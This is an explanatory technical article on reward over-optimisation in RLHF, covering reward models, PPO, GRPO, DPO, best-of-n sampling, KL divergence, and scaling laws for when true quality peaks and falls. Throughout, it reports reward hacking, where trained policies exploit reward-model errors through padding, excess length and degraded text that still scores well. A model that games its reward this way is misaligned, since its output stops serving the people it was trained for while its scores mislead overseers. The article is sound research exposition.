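# Reward over-optimisation in long reinforcement learning runs on learned preference models, and the defences against it

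## How a language model is trained against a learned preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still used. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) lists preference training as one of the main stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

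The predicted score is an imperfect measure of quality. When a run goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and then get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation. Researchers counter it by limiting how much training can change the language model, scoring aspects of quality separately, or repairing the preference model during the run.

### From comparisons to a score

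In 2020 a team at OpenAI used the method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment in full, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows how the models summarised one post. In the post, an athletic 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The model has to summarise this in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

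First, a person reads a post and two candidate summaries of it, then picks the better summary. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for this work and released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons.

The researchers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number r for a given prompt and answer. Fitting it requires a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it puts the probability that a person prefers A at

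$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose summary A scores 1.4 and summary B scores 0.4. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people made. If the contractor picked A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the scores receive a larger correction.

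The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score for the gymnastics post would not change any of the probabilities, so the comparisons don't determine whether a score of 1.4 on this post is better or worse than a 1.4 on another.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on all their data, and it came close to the accuracy of a single human rater. But when a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

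### From a score to an update

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Training repeats three steps. The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI repeated these steps for a million sampled summaries.

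Raw scores are a poor guide for updating the model. If every summary of the gymnastics post scored between 5 and 6, all of them would look worth reinforcing. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected for its prompt. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change.

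The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO typically uses a learned value function, which in language-model training is another large model that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point in the text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value function and instead compares several sampled answers to the same prompt with each other. This saves a good deal of memory, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Both methods also clip the update, so that changing an answer's probability by a large factor in a single step brings little extra gain in the training objective.

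Take four summaries of the gymnastics post with scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Under PPO, leaving aside the token-by-token detail, a value function that had predicted 0.9 would yield advantages of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and three of the four summaries would become likelier. GRPO uses the group's own mean, 1.1, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.22. This is the formula as *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on language models that play Go, sets it out:

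$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantages come to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update raises the probability of two summaries and lowers that of the other two. Because of the division, the advantages would have been the same if the four scores had been ten times closer together, at 1.13, 1.11, 1.09 and 1.07. A small gap that may be only noise in the reward model therefore changes the policy as much as a clear difference in quality.

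### Measuring how far the policy has moved

As the updates accumulate, the policy's distribution moves away from that of the reference policy, usually the model at the start of the run. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions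 in this example gives a different value, 0.51.

If the reference policy chooses between two equally likely answers, the KL divergence from it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Real policies choose among an enormous number of answers, so the divergence can be much larger. If the reference policy produces some kind of answer once in 22,000 samples, a policy that produces only that kind has a divergence of at least about 10 nats. Computing the divergence exactly would require an infeasible sum over all possible texts, so training code estimates it by averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio over sampled answers. Many runs also apply a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the divergence from the reward.

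Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to exploit a reward model and involves no training. It draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning. Experimenters like the method because they can calculate its distance from the starting policy from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for four samples. Since the distance grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so people who want to optimise harder than that use reinforcement learning.

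Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reward with its KL penalty and note that the best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the policy, as r = β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only score gaps, so that term cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy directly through the loss

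$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where y_w is the answer people chose, y_l the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each step makes the chosen answer likelier relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores rank wrongly. The policy samples no new answers during training.

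### Proxy, true and gold reward

The reward model's output is a proxy reward, the number that training maximises. The true reward is the quality it is meant to stand for, such as how well a summary conveys the gymnastics post, and nobody observes it directly. Studying the difference between the two is expensive because every measurement needs new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score is called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then measure both rewards at any point in a run.

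The effect they were measuring is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in 1975, and Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. In preference training, the true reward typically rises at first and falls later.

Over-optimisation is the phase of a run in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward through errors in the reward model rather than through quality. Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation as a kind of reward hacking, but the distinction is useful because hacking can begin well before the true reward starts to fall. For example, OpenAI's summarisation policies drifted to the maximum length allowed, partly because the raters preferred longer summaries. To the extent that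 the reward model valued length more than the raters did, the policies were earning undeserved reward while people still liked their summaries better than before. Far into over-optimisation, the damage is obvious. One heavily optimised policy began its summary of a post about gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended it in swearing.

Given this weakness, developers avoid learned rewards where they can. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for the reasoning stage of its R1 model, and excluded neural reward models to prevent reward hacking. In a later stage, however, it added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. No program can check whether a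 summary is faithful and readable, or whether a reply to an upset user strikes the right tone, so a model of human judgement is the only automatic signal available for such qualities. Some developers prompt a general language model to do the judging, but this replaces one learned proxy with another, and Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

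### How experimenters judge quality

Since the true reward is out of reach, every claim that a defence works rests on some substitute for it.

A gold reward model is cheap to run, consistent and available at every step. It cannot measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their set-up. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. If the proxy and the gold model share an error, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores.

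Human raters come closer to the target, but they disagree. In the summarisation project, contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Raters can also consistently prefer the wrong outputs. For *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI asked raters of summaries only to ensure accuracy. They favoured sentences copied whole from the source text, so the models learned to copy.

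Much recent work relies on judge models instead. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, gives 805 instructions to the evaluated model and to a fixed baseline model. For each pair of answers, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that people would prefer the evaluated model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that this rate is easy to inflate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by construction, but its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

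Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. With the same three prompts, the baseline's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the new ranking, which fits the suspicion that their training had exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

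The adjustment removes only the effect of length, so a judge's bias towards bulleted lists, for example, still affects the win rate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if each model produces both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. A policy that a long run has pushed towards uniformly long answers is likely to fail that condition, so the length-controlled win rate may be least reliable for the models whose length bias most needs correcting.

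## How true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons to measure how summaries changed with optimisation. They trained policies against one reward model at a range of KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for the summaries fell further and further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

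A second preference model, kept out of training, can replace human judges. Lambert describes a run in which researchers scored the answers with both models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the preference model used in training stopped carrying over to the second.

Observations like these show that true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to predict where the peak will lie for a different reward model.

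### The gold-model experiment

The labels from the 6-billion-parameter gold model contained no noise, so the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. The team kept 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy in most runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The team optimised it against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. Afterwards the team shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average answer before optimisation.

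One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curve appears only when they are averaged over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge, which shows that this stand-in for human judgement makes mistakes too.

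### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure distance by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes to the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d grows roughly in proportion to the change. Suppose the initial policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. Shifting these to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a divergence of 0.020 nats. A shift twice as large, to 0.7 and 0.3, produces 0.082 nats, about four times as much, while d roughly doubles from 0.14 to 0.29. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported that the preference model's score rises roughly linearly with d, which it took as a sign that most of such training stays in the region of small changes.

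The gold reward R follows a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the curves and differ between methods and between reward models. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is usually also written β.) The α term is the gain that would continue if the proxy were faithful, and the β term is a loss that grows faster than the distance.

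The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

and the height of the peak is β times that distance.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run, true reward peaks at d = e^1.5, or 4.48, which is a divergence of about 20 nats. At that point the policy's answers are 1.79 standard deviations better than at the start. The gain is 1.71 at 10 nats and 1.66 at 40 nats, so stopping anywhere in that range loses less than 8% of the maximum gain. By 100 nats the gain has fallen to 0.79, and at 148 nats the policy is no better than before training.

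Under the reinforcement learning law, whatever its coefficients, a policy at twice the distance at which true reward peaks retains 2(1 − ln 2), or 61%, of its best gain. At e times that distance (about 2.7 times), it retains none. Under the best-of-n law, no gain remains at twice the peak distance.

The best-of-n formula has been tested more rigorously than the reinforcement learning one. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new part of the curve well, which is a stronger test than fitting existing data. The reinforcement learning formula had no such test, and it can't hold near the start of a run because its slope there would be infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) made the extrapolations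 substantially worse, and using a power of d required another coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although it eventually rises roughly in proportion to d.

True reward can also follow other courses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses best-of-n and related ways of selecting answers without training, and lists four possibilities: true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Under the paper's assumptions, it changes direction at most once, so a developer who can measure true reward at a few settings can search for the peak without worrying about a second one further on.

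### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher peaks at greater distances. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across reward models and let only β fall as the models grew. Because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small drop in β moves it considerably. Reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example above would move the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raise its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

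More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β did not follow a simple formula as the amount of data changed. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Repeating the data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

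The team suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever their size and training data, and their results weakly supported this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. The study trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judge models that read two stories and pick the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuned on Reddit votes, served as the gold model. In one comparison, a judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%. People wrote the stories in the test pairs, and a judge's accuracy on those poorly predicts how it will rank what a policy writes after hundreds of updates.

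Policy size made little difference in the original experiment. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner.

Raychev and colleagues did see larger policies peak sooner under a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion policy at around step 320 and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. Under a judge that gave its verdict at once, the 8-billion policy kept improving until step 450. These results don't flatly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who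 located the peak by divergence rather than by training step. Raychev and colleagues' divergence figures were too heavily smoothed to show whether the large policy also peaked at a smaller divergence or only got there in fewer steps. The question remains open, because Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, Raychev and colleagues tested only four, and the training methods differed.

Across eight matched set-ups in the newer runs, policies trained against judges that answered at once fell by an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and their last recorded step. Those trained against judges that reasoned first fell by an average of 130. A 130-point fall means that the gold judge would prefer the policy at its peak in 68% of comparisons, and a 60-point fall means it would do so in 59%. In one case the loss cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning the judge. A policy trained against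 a fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 points that a policy trained against the same judge without fine-tuning had at that step.

Other teams have found the same rise and fall in different setups. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model of 7 billion, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses no gold model. It scores best-of-n selection on tasks whose answers a program can check, and finds that the proxy score can keep rising after the share of correct answers has started to fall. This result rules out one worry about the earlier work, that the decline might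 be an artefact of comparing two learned models.

### Divergence during a run and across methods

Gao and colleagues report that in a PPO run without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This suggests that successive updates keep pushing the policy in the same direction, because updates in unrelated directions would partly cancel and the divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

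This allows the reinforcement learning law to be restated in terms of training time. If the best checkpoint comes at step 1,000 and d keeps growing at the same rate, the policy will have lost 39% of its gain by step 2,000 and all of it by about step 2,700. Real runs will deviate from this because PPO's limit on each update slows the growth and a KL penalty makes the divergence level off. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The 6-billion-parameter policy also moved less in a given number of steps than the smaller one.

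KL divergence from the initial policy is a good measure of how hard a policy has been optimised, but only within one method. The gold reward under best-of-n can be well past its peak by 10 nats, whereas PPO needs much more divergence both to improve the policy and to damage it. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats, while the PPO plots extended to 150.

The reason is that KL divergence counts every change in the distribution, whether or not it affects the reward. A policy that replaces "do not" with "don't" everywhere has moved away from its starting point without getting better or worse. A change that adds little divergence can also alter behaviour a great deal. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the initial policy produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and the changes that do not raise the reward accumulate along with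 those that do. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first but reached a higher gold reward in the end.

The two scales are also calculated differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues average half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio over sampled answers, because the plain average of the logarithm is noisy and can be negative. For best-of-n, they and Gao and colleagues use ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence.

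Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of which the reward model prefers. Best-of-four sampling returns the worse answer only when all four samples are that answer, which happens one time in 16. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With 1,000 samples the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true value cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the n samples. Beirami and colleagues can guarantee this if n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one. Long answers easily meet this condition when n is moderate. With 60,000 samples, every answer would need a probability far below one in 3.6 billion, which a reply as short as "A sponge" probably doesn't have. Some of the best-of-n law's points may therefore be too far to the right.

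### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model that could mis-score new answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. All three methods apply a loss to the gap between the policy's implied scores for the chosen and rejected answers. DPO uses a logistic loss, IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target gap, and SLiC uses a hinge loss that falls to zero once the gap is large enough.

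The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to its reference. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' summaries of 256 unseen posts with human-written ones, and the policies' win rate stood in for the gold reward. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's divergence from its reference grew. When the constraint was weak, the models usually performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse while the divergence kept increasing.

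The reinforcement learning law also fits these curves, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the law Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The DPO results therefore support d as the right measure of distance and the hump as the right general shape, but they don't show which of the two formulas is correct.

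Model size affected over-optimisation more here than policy size had in the PPO experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. This may still be consistent with the PPO findings, because in DPO one network serves as both policy and implied reward model. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the reward model too, and larger reward models reduced over-optimisation in the PPO experiments.

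A policy can over-optimise on a fixed set of comparisons because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers in the data. Many policies can therefore achieve the same loss, including some that give most of their probability to answers nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, win rate had no clear relation to either the training loss or how accurately the implied reward ranked pairs, so these usual training statistics alone would not have shown when to stop.

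### The limit set by the number of comparisons

The laws of 2022 take the reward model as given. They describe what happens as a policy moves further from its start, but give no clean rule for how the best distance depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They proved that in a simplified model of preference training,

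$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here Δ is the gain in average gold reward over the initial policy, and σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across answers. K is the divergence budget, the largest average KL divergence from the initial policy allowed in training, in nats. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is larger, comparisons collected for one prompt give the policy more information about other prompts.

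In the model, the gold reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and each prompt has a random selection of these answers available. The initial policy picks one without any information about their rewards, and the trained policy picks one using the comparisons.

The proof derives two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL budget K. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the reward above the mean, where t is positive. Because rewards under the initial policy are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t to minimise the right-hand side gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). The limit exists because a policy can average far above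 the mean only by concentrating on rare answers, which requires it to diverge from the initial policy.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average no more than 2pM are available for a given prompt. An answer that appears in no comparison has an expected reward equal to the mean, so choosing it gains nothing. The trained policy can at most pick the best of the available answers that do appear. The highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and setting N to about 2pM leads to the second term in the bound. Neither argument depends on how the reward model was trained, so a better way of fitting it to the same comparisons cannot raise the bound.

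Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000. Then ln(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, and the largest possible gain is √15.2, or 3.90 standard deviations. Doubling the data to 200,000 comparisons raises the logarithm to 8.3 and the limit to 4.07, an improvement of about 4.5%. It also raises the useful divergence budget by ln 2, or 0.7 nats. If the budget stays at 7.6 nats, the extra labels don't raise the limit. Doubling the limit would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

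Aouad and colleagues also showed that the bound is nearly attainable. If the comparisons cover every pair within a small set of answers, they reveal its ranking, and a policy that uses the ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and the amount of relevant data are large. Noisy labels reduce the gain for small datasets but leave the general form unchanged. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow with ln(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Beyond that budget the bound only levels off, so it does not predict how far quality will fall if training continues.

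To test the dependence on M, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs of answers per prompt. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers selected among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any selection strength. They selected answers using best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights the stored answers by the exponential of their proxy score to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

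They then fitted the peak gain with four functions of M, each with two free coefficients. With the smallest proxy, exact labels and best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance, ln M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. The table gives the two leading candidates in seven of the ten settings. In the other three, √(ln M) fitted best.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √(ln M) | R² for ln M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
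| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence about which logarithmic form is right. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, ln M fits slightly better than √(ln M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range a graph of √(ln M) against ln M is almost a straight line. Telling the two apart would take a much wider range of dataset sizes. For a developer, either form means that each doubling of the data brings a small and roughly constant improvement.

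Another limitation is that the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The theorem also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that the researchers examined. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend closely on that assumption.

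Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, which is the main gap in their evidence about long training runs. Best-of-n and tilting both choose among answers that the initial model had already written. With 8,192 stored answers per prompt, tilting cannot move more than ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the uniform distribution over them. PPO runs can move more than ten times as far and produce text that the initial model would almost never write. The paper leaves the test with trained policies to future work.

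## How a policy drifts during a long run

The fitted laws can predict where true reward will peak, but they don't explain why it stops rising. Part of the reason is random error in the reward model, which wastes some of the optimisation from the first update onwards. True reward usually falls only when something more systematic goes wrong. The policy may write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, exploit surface features that the reward model overvalues, or neglect aspects of quality that the reward model doesn't measure.

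### Selection for noise

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error. The answers with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky, and any method that favours high scores also favours lucky errors. Gao and colleagues write X for the true reward, Z for an independent error and X̂ = X + Z for the proxy reward. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

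$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\left(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) is the share of the apparent gain that is real. It is the slope of an ordinary regression of true reward, X, on proxy reward, X + Z. Because the error Z is independent of X, the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z).

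If the true reward and the error both average zero and have equal variances, the true reward accounts for half of the score's variance, so an answer that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1. If the error has a quarter of the true reward's variance, the share is 80% and the expected true reward is 1.6. If the error has three times the true reward's variance, the share is 25% and the expected true reward is 0.5.

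Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. True reward is a fixed, positive share of any gain in proxy reward, so raising the proxy reward from 8 to 10 adds as much true reward as raising it from 0 to 2. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall while proxy reward rose, so the errors in their experiment either had some other distribution or depended on the answer. They therefore use noise to explain only the steady part of the gap, the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and the α term in the law for gold reward, and not the fall itself.

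### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model often learns from comparisons of answers that the starting model wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of answers that were not in its training data, and its errors on them can be large and all in one direction.

If all the summaries in the comparisons had 20 to 40 tokens, and the longer ones were better because they left out less of the post, a rule that adds a fixed amount to the score for every extra token would fit the data well. The rule would also give a large bonus to a policy that writes 200-token summaries, although none of the comparisons included summaries that long. Gao and colleagues give a similar example, and report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

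"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the policy's shift towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data is mainly responsible for the fall in gold reward, and for most of the β term in the paper's formula for that reward. The smaller β of larger reward models would then mean that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately. This is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not separate the shift from other causes.

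*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares two runs that used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour instead of from comparisons. In one run the reward stayed frozen, and in the other the researchers kept refitting it as the policy changed. Over 1,250 steps, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens under the frozen reward, but only from 553 to 648 under the refitted one.

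We would expect this result from distribution shift, since the runs differed mainly in whether the reward was refitted as the policy changed. Refitting may also have helped more directly, by penalising any visible difference from the expert answers, including differences in length. The result concerns one kind of failure in one matched pair of runs, so it doesn't show that refitting prevents other kinds. Importance-weighted retraining is another response to distribution shift. It gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write.

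### Length, flattery and formatting

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors more easily when they come from a spurious feature, which accompanies quality in the comparisons without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of information, and it will then reward padding too. A single habit like padding can raise the score on every prompt, whereas random errors differ from answer to answer, so the policy can't learn a general rule for exploiting them.

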